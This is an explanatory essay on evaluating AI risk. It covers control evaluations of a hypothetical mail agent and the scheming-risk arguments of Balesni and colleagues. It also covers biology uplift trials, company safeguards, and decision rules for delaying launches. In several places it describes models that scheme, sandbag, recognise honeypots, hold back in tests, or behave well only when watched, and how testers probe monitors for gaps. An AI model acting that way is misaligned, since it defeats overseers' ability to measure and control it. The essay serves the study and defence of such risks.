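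In the mail agent's test week, the testers played strangers trying to trick it. Suppose the company has since added a filter for outgoing mail and a person who approves messages to new addresses. For a control evaluation, the company would put a dummy salary list among the personnel records and tell a team to get it out by any means open to the agent. If the list leaves the company, the safeguards aren't good enough, even if nobody has shown that the agent would ever try to send it.

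### Assuming the worst

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, study systems that covertly pursue aims their developers didn't intend. They split the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(the outcome, if it does)

Disputes tend to stall on the middle factor. Suppose two reviewers agree that a system can scheme, but one puts the chance that it will at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 2. If they also agree that a scheming system would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the outcome during its whole deployment despite the safeguards, the first reviewer puts the risk at one in a million and the second at 1 in 2,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of 500, but neither is above 1 in 1,000. People who run a control evaluation set the middle factor to 1 and try to measure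 the last one.

They do this because the middle factor is hard to measure. Balesni and colleagues think evidence of good behaviour can support a safety case but can't yet be its main argument. Testers can offer a model honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, but a scheming model may recognise them. Even if a honeypot is perfectly realistic, the model might decline it because it judges the risk of getting caught too high. It might also misbehave only rarely. A model that takes one opportunity in 10,000 has a 90 percent chance of passing 1,000 honeypots, yet it would misbehave about 100 times in a million real opportunities.

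Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber and the harm to the theft of a diamond. A control argument is that the robber can't take the diamond because he is in jail. This argument doesn't depend on the robber's character, and the jail's owners can test the jail by locking up someone who is good at escaping.

The same approach makes the architectural argument about the mail agent testable. The head of security's claim that no barrier would reliably stop a leak becomes a prediction that a skilled team using only the agent's tools will leak the salary list within two weeks.

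Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can refute the claim that attackers will defeat some protection unless the claim includes a time limit. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that somebody will guess it, because they might do so next year.

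### What a pass requires

If the testers are worse than the system at getting past the safeguards, their failure is weak evidence that the system would fail too. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that the testers are better, but they give reasons to think it plausible for now. Testers can study the company's security procedures, use tools the system lacks and get help from weaker models they trust. They can also learn from failed attempts, whereas a failed attempt in real use would probably expose the system.

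Testers who can retry can make up for a considerable lack of skill. Suppose a hostile agent would get one real attempt, with a 5 percent chance of success. Testers who succeed in only 1 percent of attempts still have a 45 percent chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 300. Retrying doesn't help if the testers would never think of the attack that would work.

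Testers may also have reasons not to find flaws, since doing so can delay a launch their employer wants. For this reason, the sales director shouldn't choose the team that tests the mail agent. Balesni and colleagues suggest basing testers' pay partly on the flaws they find, not tying it directly to the company's success, and including outsiders among the testers.

The test conditions also have to resemble real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges evaluations by their construct validity (whether they measure what they are meant to), content validity (whether they cover all of it) and external validity (whether the findings carry over to other settings). If the dummy list has "test" in its file name, the filter may be reacting to the name instead of the contents, so the test lacks construct validity. If the testers target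 only personnel records, the test doesn't cover the contracts. And if the reviewer knows about the test and has ten messages to check instead of 200, the result may not hold in an ordinary week.

Kaur adds that passing should reflect robustness and not just practice at the test. Engineers who see exactly how an attack worked can block that attack and pass the repeat test while the system remains vulnerable to others. Balesni and colleagues therefore suggest limiting what the safeguards' developers learn about successful attacks, so that they have to make more general fixes.

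Passing a control evaluation tells us about a model only while its safeguards are running, and anyone who stole the model's weights could run it without them. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in the company's monitoring as it stood in July. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked. How often safeguards run can matter more than how well they work. If they stop 99 percent of harmful attempts but run in only 95 percent of sessions, about 6 percent of randomly timed attempts succeed, five in six of them in sessions where the safeguards aren't running.

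### A pass is another null result

A system passes a control evaluation when testers look for a way through its safeguards and find none. Interpreting that result requires estimating how likely the testers were to find one if it existed. The company could test the testers, but that test might also be faulty, as might any test used to check it.

The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar circle in physics, which he called the experimenters' regress. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, but six other experiments failed to find them. To settle the dispute, physicists needed to know whose detector worked, but a detector works only if it gives the right answer, and they disagreed about what that was. According to *Scientific Promise* (2026), Weber rejected as invalid any attempted replication that didn't find the supposed signal. Collins concluded that scientists escape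 such circles by negotiation, which depends on things like their careers and social interests.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the philosopher Allan Franklin's reply that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results. Weber's critics had shared their data and analysis programs with one another, and had tried Weber's preferred analysis on their own data. When they fed acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors, their own method picked up the pulses and Weber's did not.

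Detecting the pulses let the critics avoid circular reasoning. They had seen their equipment respond to a signal they knew was there, so they didn't have to use one failure to find something as support for another. Planting known weaknesses in copies of the mail agent serves the same purpose. For a control evaluation, the company would plant known weaknesses in the safeguards.

A null result that passes this check still rules out only effects large enough for the method to detect. Weber's critics had shown only that there were no gravitational waves as strong as he claimed, and far more sensitive detectors registered one in 2015. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), which is about methods for studying the insides of neural networks, recommends that every null result state the smallest effect the method could have detected. The company's report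 should therefore describe how badly it had weakened the copies, how many of them the team broke, and how long the team then spent failing to break the real system, rather than claim that the safeguards work.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin calls the gravity-wave case untypical of physics experiments. The comparison depends on how adequate the substitute signal is. A realistic substitute is harder to make for safeguards, because people can only plant weaknesses they have already thought of.

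### When to stop testing the testers

The company can specify what kind of attacker its safeguards should stop, with what tools and in how much time, since they don't need to hold against every conceivable attacker. It can then measure how often testers of that strength succeed against weakened copies.

The company can then add a safety margin by giving the testers more than the agent would have, such as twice the time or a full description of the safeguards. If the testers still fail, a moderate mistake about the agent's ability wouldn't change the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the task. For example, the margin is wider if the testers succeed only after the company turns off three of the four safeguards than if they succeed after it turns off one.

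Repeated tests add less evidence when they aren't independent. Suppose the same model plays the attacker every time, and there is a 5 percent chance that it always holds back in tests. Failed campaigns can then reduce the odds of danger by at most a factor of 20, however many there are. Kaur makes the general point that if every result depends on one strategy the model adopts when it suspects a test, more tests can't reveal more than that strategy does. The company would learn more by using human teams and several unrelated models as attackers.

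Testing also has to continue after launch, because new attacks appear and reviewers who see nothing wrong for months become less alert. Balesni and colleagues suggest regular simulated attacks. Before launch, they would have one team propose attacks and another defend the safeguards, while a judge decides which attacks are fair and whether the safeguards withstood them. The rounds end when the attackers can't propose another attack the judge will accept, but they can resume at any time, and the judge can pause the deployment. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues more generally that security claims must develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. So people stop asking for further tests when the remaining doubts are small enough for the decision they face, and a successful attack is a reason to start testing again.

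### The cost of assuming hostility

Planning for a hostile agent may waste money if the agent is well behaved. Suppose it writes to 200 new addresses each working day and a reviewer spends a minute on each message. The review would take about 830 hours a year and cost about $25,000 at $30 an hour.

Herley explains why such costs tend to grow. A successful attack will show a company that it underestimated attackers, but nothing will show that it overestimated them. The company can therefore justify another safeguard by imagining a new attack, but no observation can show that an existing safeguard is unnecessary. Herley also criticises a textbook for claiming that attackers "can (and will)" use any available means, since many possible attacks never happen.

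One answer is that a test can assume the agent is hostile without claiming that it is, just as a bank can test its vault without suspecting its cashiers. The assumption is also plausible for the mail agent, because a stranger's e-mail could give it a hostile aim even if it has none of its own. The reviewer would also catch some unintentional mistakes.

Control evaluations can also give a company reason to remove a safeguard. The company can switch one off and let the same team try again. If the team reliably breaks weakened copies but still fails here, the company probably doesn't need that safeguard against attackers of that strength. This doesn't contradict Herley's result, which is about what security requires in general, without a stated attacker or deadline. But the team's failure is another null result, and a safeguard that seems unnecessary today may later stop an attack when another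 safeguard fails.

The cost objection is stronger when the question is how much to spend. Suppose a leak would cost $1 million, and the reviewer would cut a hostile agent's chance of causing one during the year from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. That protection is worth about $50,000, twice what it costs, to someone who puts the chance of hostility at 1 in 2, but only about $100 to someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000. A control evaluation can't settle this disagreement because it leaves out the probability of hostility by design. Evidence about the agent's behaviour, which Balesni and colleagues would allow only as support, matters much more here.

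### Systems more able than their testers

The other main difficulty is that human testers may be unable to stand in for a system that is much better than they are at finding ways around safeguards. Balesni and colleagues say it is unclear whether testers could ever be good enough to do this for sufficiently capable systems. Clymer and colleagues warn that a system whose work surpasses anything people can do might also plan to evade safeguards in ways no tester has considered.

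They offer a partial reply. A system can't devote all its computing power to planning an escape because it has other work to do, so it might be superhuman at that work and still lose to a team that spends months only on attacks. They add that it's unclear how far this argument extends. It seems most convincing when the system's spare capacity is small and someone has measured it.

Developers can also use the model itself, or a version trained to attack, as the attacker. The attacker then has the same underlying ability as the system, but the result depends on whether it is really trying, which brings back all the problems of elicitation. Planted weaknesses help show that it tries on problems people understand, but not on problems they can't yet imagine. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* leaves comparison with an independent standard out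 of its framework because there are no established gold-standard measures for what these evaluations are meant to measure.

A failed control evaluation is informative however capable the system is. If the model gets the dummy list out, the company knows its safeguards are inadequate and no longer needs the architectural argument to show it. A pass becomes weaker evidence as the system surpasses its testers. The developer can still limit what the system can reach, so that less depends on whether the testers thought of everything.

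## Biological weapons, null trials and precautionary safeguards

A company can test its data safeguards by hiding a dummy salary list among its records and checking whether the list leaks. Nobody can ethically run the same kind of test for a biological weapon, because volunteers would have to make one. Researchers instead measure how much AI helps people with harmless tasks that require similar skills. Several of these trials have found little or no effect, but Anthropic and OpenAI have still restricted their models.

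### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they worry about, such as novices with no laboratory training, and randomly give them either internet access alone or internet access plus an AI system. Graders who don't know who had the AI then score the work. Without the internet-only group, the researchers would credit the AI with what its users could have found through a search engine.

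*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a third condition in which the AI works alone, to show whether the people contribute anything or just pass on its answers. The paper measures uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. If 18 in 100 succeed with AI and 6 in 100 without, the uplift is 3. If nobody succeeds without AI but some people do with it, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as the most serious warning. Reports of the ratio should include the underlying rates, because a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 and a rise from 10 to 50 percent are both fivefold.

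The harmless tasks are only stand-ins for the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues would first check that results on a stand-in predict results on similar harmless tasks, and suggest that the stand-in results should explain at least a quarter of the variation in the others. Up to three quarters could still be unexplained, and researchers would still have to infer from harmless tasks to a weapon.

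### The studies of 2024

In an early trial published in January 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. All of them had internet access, and half also had GPT-4. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant. The experts' difference would have been significant, OpenAI said, if it had tested only overall accuracy and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report results both with and without them.

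In the same month, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, reported on about a dozen small teams that spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional attack. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and teams with a language model did not score higher than teams without one by a statistically significant margin.

Both studies used models from 2023 and evaluated only what people wrote. Someone who writes a good plan may not be able to carry it out, and someone with a poor plan might improve it in the lab.

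### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

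Participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are roughly compatible with any true ratio in that interval, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

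Other results suggest that AI may help somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because people who are ahead at one stage of a task will usually be ahead at the next. The researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

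Models that did so well on biology exams may have helped so little partly because laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models also often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, errors that novices would struggle to notice. In addition, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, which a model might have used to spot a problem. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

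*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based work. Novices, including ten from subjects such as English and philosophy, worked on biology questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The AI often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were not making full use of it. The two trials' results are consistent if AI mostly helps with the parts of biology that people can do at a desk.

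Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their trial didn't require anyone to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so it doesn't show that a novice could do these things with AI. They also say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The participants used models that were current in mid-2025. GPT-5 became available partway through the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. All of these models are now well over a year old.

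### What "no significant difference" leaves open

An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the results would be if AI made no difference. Unsurprising results may mean that AI really makes no difference, or that the trial had too few people to detect one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Far fewer people succeeded, so if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

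Vaccaro and colleagues propose an equivalence test instead. Researchers name the smallest effect that would be dangerous. They then assume an effect of at least that size until the results rule it out, as in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for absent capabilities. The usual version also tests for an effect that is too large in the other direction, but for safety only the upper limit matters. Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest dangerous effect, since here a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

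Whether the Active Site result is reassuring therefore depends on what counts as dangerous. The table is based on an assumed success rate of 6.6 percent without AI, a standard approximation for the sample size, and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

| Smallest effect that would be dangerous | Does the trial's main result rule it out? | People needed per group for a 95 percent chance of detecting it |
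|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the success rate | No | About 440 |
| AI triples it | Yes, but narrowly | About 140 |
| AI multiplies it by five | Yes | About 45 |

The middle row is fragile, because two more successes with AI would have pushed the upper limit above three. But the last row is solid, and Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as their example of an effect worth worrying about. Although the trial was underpowered, it is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices five times as likely to complete this work in eight weeks.

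Fivefold may be too lenient a standard, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Anyone who would object to a much smaller increase needs a trial that can rule out a smaller uplift.

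### The precautions of 2025

Both companies acted before anyone had the Active Site result. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, the third level of safeguards in its own policy, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), which covers uplift trials, attempts by experts to misuse the model and tests of virology knowledge, the company could not rule out the degree of uplift for which its policy requires that level. In one small trial, people who drafted a plan for acquiring a weapon scored 63 percent on average with Opus 4 and 25 percent with only the internet, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had treated a fivefold uplift as a sign of significant extra risk. The result was below that threshold, but not far enough below it to be reassuring with so few participants.

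The protections included filters that check conversations in real time. Anthropic's report on them also lists later monitoring, limits on access, payments to outsiders who find a way past the filters, and a process for closing such gaps quickly. Separate measures made the model's weights harder to steal.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as having "High" biological capability, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution.

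Neither company had seen the harm or even a clear demonstration of the ability, but they could no longer argue that their models lacked the ability. Until then, as one of the Active Site trial's organisers explains in a post for METR (2026), companies could point to models doing worse than experts on biology tests. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A high score on such a test doesn't show that a novice could do the work with a model's help, but it removes one reason for doubting it.

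Participants in the Active Site trial could use Opus 4 with its filters off, so the later result is directly relevant to Anthropic's decision. It suggests that novices were less dangerous than many people had feared, and the post reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk. The result doesn't make the decision a mistake, because Anthropic had to choose with the evidence available in May. The trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

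### How the companies rate their models now

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons capability. A model has "CB-1" capability if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the first threshold but not the second, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two November versions are one underlying model. Access is divided as it was for the previous versions. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical researchers can apply for access to Mythos.

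OpenAI rates both its current flagship models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The company uses separate tests for its next level, Critical.

Outsiders have checked parts of this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable in biology but not distinctly better than its predecessors. It also found that an early version with its external filters off rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have stopped these requests, but the early version had little other protection if the filters failed.

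According to MCNAIR's review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's judgement about the higher threshold rests mostly on experts finding the model's strategic judgement and ideas inadequate. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A handful of specialists failing to get much from the model is weak evidence about what a well-funded team could do with it in a year.

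The biological section of Anthropic's August 2026 report rates the risk as low but not negligible. It says the company's models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the threshold for new weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had rewritten that threshold. A model used to meet it if it could "significantly help" such attackers with new weapons, but now it must be able to replace scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the new version describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about focusing on only one route. For example, a team that already has experts might lack a specific piece of knowledge that a single conversation could supply.

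### Eleven months without filters

The same section discloses that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the records of what the filters would have blocked. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out even an attacker with basic skills.

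Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is some evidence that few contractors had bad intentions. A sceptic could also cite it as evidence that the filters make little difference, but the danger comes from very rare people. If one person in a million would use a model to pursue a biological weapon, a group of 50,000 has about a 5 percent chance of containing one. The search was therefore unlikely to find such a person even if Sonnet 5 missed nothing.

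The failure is better evidence about the safeguards than about the threat. Anthropic concluded that similar unknown gaps had become more likely, and it raised its rating of the biological risk from very low in February to low. The February report had not considered the contractors' platforms.

### The argument for acting early

A developer that waits for a real attack before adding filters has waited too long, because a pandemic can't be reversed. METR's post says the recent biological filters probably took teams of engineers months to build, and recommends developing such filters before a trial shows an urgent need. Using filters early also lets a company find out which harmless questions they block by mistake.

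Small probabilities can still matter. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Anthropic puts the chance that each well-resourced group attempts a new weapon at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon or accidentally releases it at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range he reports is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches about ten such groups. He thinks several of the figures are too low, especially for states that believe they could succeed.

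Anthropic observes that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 implies expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. If those losses are $200 billion a year, the top of the range implies expected losses of about $40 billion a year and the bottom about $100 million. If AI accounts for a tenth of the risk and filters prevent half of that tenth, they save $2 billion a year at the top of the range and $5 million at the bottom. Anthropic expects that the worst weapons could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, which would raise both figures at least tenfold.

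There is also evidence that some people with relevant skills try to misuse AI models for biological work. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose work with the models could have supported biological weapons development. Much legitimate science also fits that description, so these cases show that the worry has some basis in fact, but not that Claude would have made the difference.

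### The argument against

Nobody has measured how much risk the safeguards remove. The tenth and the half in the calculation above are guesses, and with different guesses the filters might be worth very little. Someone Claude refuses can try another model, a textbook or a colleague. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic assesses both the total risk from its models and the risk they add given that other developers' models exist, and the added risk can be much smaller.

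The drawbacks of safeguards are easier to see. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company reduced the number of blocks by about 85 percent to cut false alarms, but continued to bar areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had therefore concluded that most of the original blocks were unnecessary. Even the remaining ones may be a heavy burden for a laboratory that studies vaccines. The claim that safeguards impose little burden is true of a narrow filter that most users never notice, but not of a block on most of a science.

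Critics also point to obstacles that no chatbot removes, such as the need for materials, equipment, practice and time. The novices in the Active Site trial mostly failed even though they had a fully equipped laboratory. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute how much the need for hands-on skill protects against attacks, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. That case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire such skill, but not how often, because people who try and give up rarely become case studies. Skill in making explosives also may not carry over to working with living organisms.

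On balance, the evidence supports narrow filters for known dangerous subjects much better than wide blocks. The filters are worthwhile even if they only slightly reduce a very large loss, and a company can withdraw them. The wide block on Fable 5 was defensible as a temporary measure while Anthropic worked out what to block, but each further month would have needed a better reason.

### What would change each side's mind

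A sceptic about the danger should take it more seriously if novices with current models do much better in a laboratory than novices without them. METR's post gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of such a result. From the Active Site baseline of 7 percent, that would mean about 22 percent of novices completing the core tasks. Good evidence that a model supplied the missing step in a real attempt would be even stronger.

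Supporters of precaution should relax their demands if a trial of about 440 people per group, with current models and well-trained users, ruled out even a doubling. They should also give weight to a careful count of the research that filters delay. The trial would not settle how dangerous skilled teams could be, since they may gain more from AI because they can recognise its mistakes. Expert teams are harder to study because experts are scarce and researchers must decide what counts as success at something new. METR's post urges researchers to start piloting such studies now.

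Any result will also be out of date when it arrives. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, most of it fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap, and the post suggests running trials about twice a year. Between trials, a company could operate at somewhat higher risk for a few months if misuse is unlikely and it can still tighten the safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues would fill these gaps by predicting a new model's uplift from its test scores, using earlier trials to estimate how the two are related. That relationship needs checking, because nearly all of Active Site's novices failed to finish the work even though they had models that beat most virologists on written tests.

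## Who must prove what, and how strongly

Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Opus 4 without having shown that the model was dangerous, and the company with the mail agent may have to decide on equally incomplete evidence. The standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts, depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The burden of proof, or which side must supply the evidence, is a separate choice that lawmakers have made in different ways.

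### When to hold back

The company can make two mistakes. It can launch an agent that has a serious flaw, or it can hold back a sound one. Let *p* be the probability of a serious flaw, *D* the average cost of launching a flawed agent, and *S* the cost of holding back a sound one. Launching then has an expected cost of *p* × *D*, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *S*. The company should hold back when

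*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *S*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *D* gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *S* / *D*

The left side is the odds that the system is dangerous. The loss ratio, *D*/*S*, is the loss from letting a dangerous system through divided by the loss from needlessly holding back a safe one. So the company should hold the system back when the odds of danger exceed one divided by the loss ratio.

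If a needless delay and a launch that goes wrong are equally bad, delay is justified when the probability of danger is above 50 percent. If the launch that goes wrong is 10 times worse, the threshold falls to about 9 percent, and if it is 100 times worse, to about 1 percent. The same reasoning supports a high threshold for criminal convictions. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies convicting only when guilt is more than about 91 percent probable. Someone who wants equally strong proof of danger before delaying a launch is treating a needless delay as ten times worse than a launch that goes wrong.

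The estimated chance that the mail agent had a serious flaw fell from 30 percent to 25 percent after the weak test, or to 4.5 percent after the strong one. These are odds of 0.33 and 0.047. Suppose a leak would cost $1 million and thieves would exploit about half of all serious flaws, so launching a flawed agent would cost $500,000 on average. If holding back a sound agent for a year would lose $5,000 of business, the loss ratio is 100 and the threshold odds are 0.01, so the company should hold back after either test. If the delay would cost $50,000, the ratio is 10 and the threshold odds are 0.1, so the company should hold back after the weak test but launch after the strong one.

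The head of security and the sales director can also work backwards from the probabilities to the loss ratio that would justify holding back. The ratio must be above 3 at a probability of 25 percent, and above 21 at 4.5 percent. After the strong test, they could stop arguing about whether the agent is dangerous and find out how much slow replies cost.

### What the simple rule leaves out

The company often has better options than immediately launching or holding back, such as testing again. If the weak test has left a 25 percent chance of a flaw and the loss ratio is 10, holding back has an expected cost of $37,500 (75 percent of $50,000). The company could instead add the strong test, launching if the attackers find nothing and holding back if they report a leak. It would then launch a flawed agent 2.5 percent of the time and hold back a sound one 7.5 percent of the time, at an expected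 cost of $16,250. The strong test is therefore worth up to about $21,000.

With a loss ratio of 100, the same test is worth nothing for this decision. A clean result would lower the probability of a flaw to 3.6 percent, still above the 1 percent threshold, so the company would hold back regardless of what the attackers found. Two independent strong tests could change the decision, but they would save only about $1,800 on average because holding back costs so little in this case. Skilled attackers would probably charge more than that.

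A partial measure may be better than more testing. Most customers who write to the company don't need anything from its personnel records or confidential contracts. Suppose it takes those files out of the agent's reach, and that this prevents 95 percent of the expected loss from a flaw but also gives up a fifth of the agent's benefit. The expected costs are then as follows:

| Chance of a flaw | Loss ratio | Launch with full access | Launch without the sensitive files | Hold back |
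|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | $125,000 | $13,750 | $37,500 |
| 25% | 100 | $125,000 | $7,000 | $3,750 |
| 4.5% | 10 | $22,500 | $10,675 | $47,750 |
| 4.5% | 100 | $22,500 | $2,080 | $4,775 |

Launching without the sensitive files is the best choice in three of the four cases. The company should hold the agent back entirely only if it has run just the weak test and delay would do it little harm. Launching with full access is never the best choice, even where the simple rule favoured launching. These results depend heavily on the invented 95 percent figure, so someone should check that there are no copies of the files in another folder.

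Reversibility also affects the decision. The company can end a delay next Monday, but it can't get a personnel record back from a thief. A reversible choice lets the company change course as it learns more, which is a reason to hold back briefly even when the expected losses are about equal. But delay can do permanent damage too. Some customers won't return, and if the delayed system could help doctors catch cancers earlier, some patients would die before they could benefit. The harm from delay also grows over time, so a decision to hold back should include a date for reconsidering it.

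The rule is least helpful when the possible loss is enormous. With a loss ratio of a million, the threshold is about one in a million. If the initial chance of a flaw is 30 percent, clean results from six independent strong tests would be just enough to reach it. But if there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that all six tests would miss any flaw for the same reason, the odds of a flaw can't fall below about 1 in 2,300, more than 400 times the threshold. Nobody could meet such a standard by testing alone, and small changes in a guessed loss ratio would decide the outcome.

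### Affirmative safety

The burden of proof matters because the two sides rarely agree on a threshold. If the head of security must show that a flaw is more likely than not, the agent launches even if the chance of a flaw is 25 percent. If the sales director must instead show that the chance is below 1 percent, the agent stays off even at 4.5 percent. When the chance is between 1 and 50 percent, the outcome depends on who has the burden.

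Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that the developer should bear the burden of proof. A regulator would list the kinds of disaster it wants to prevent and set an acceptable risk for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

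Under the decision rule, a limit of 1 in 100,000 implies that allowing the danger would be about 100,000 times as bad as a needless delay. The limits don't specify a time period, and a real regulator would need to add one. For example, if each of 20 models had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster every year, the total chance of a disaster over ten years would be about 1 in 500.

The proposal borrows from other industries. Designers of American nuclear reactors must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years. The US regulator also wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1 percent of certain other risks that Americans face, which is much stricter than a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal accident. Under an international standard for safety-related electronics, a failure counts as "incredible" only if its chance is below 1 in 10 million.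 Even makers of cribs often have to provide evidence that the cribs are safe before selling them.

Wasil and colleagues want more than good test results from AI developers, and would also accept evidence about a model's internal workings and how the developer trained it. In one suggested exercise, developers receive perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when there are signs that someone is watching. All the models behave identically on the inputs provided, so the developers have to identify the deceptive ones by examining their internals. The exercise resembles planting weaknesses in copies of the mail agent. Regulators would also examine the developer's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

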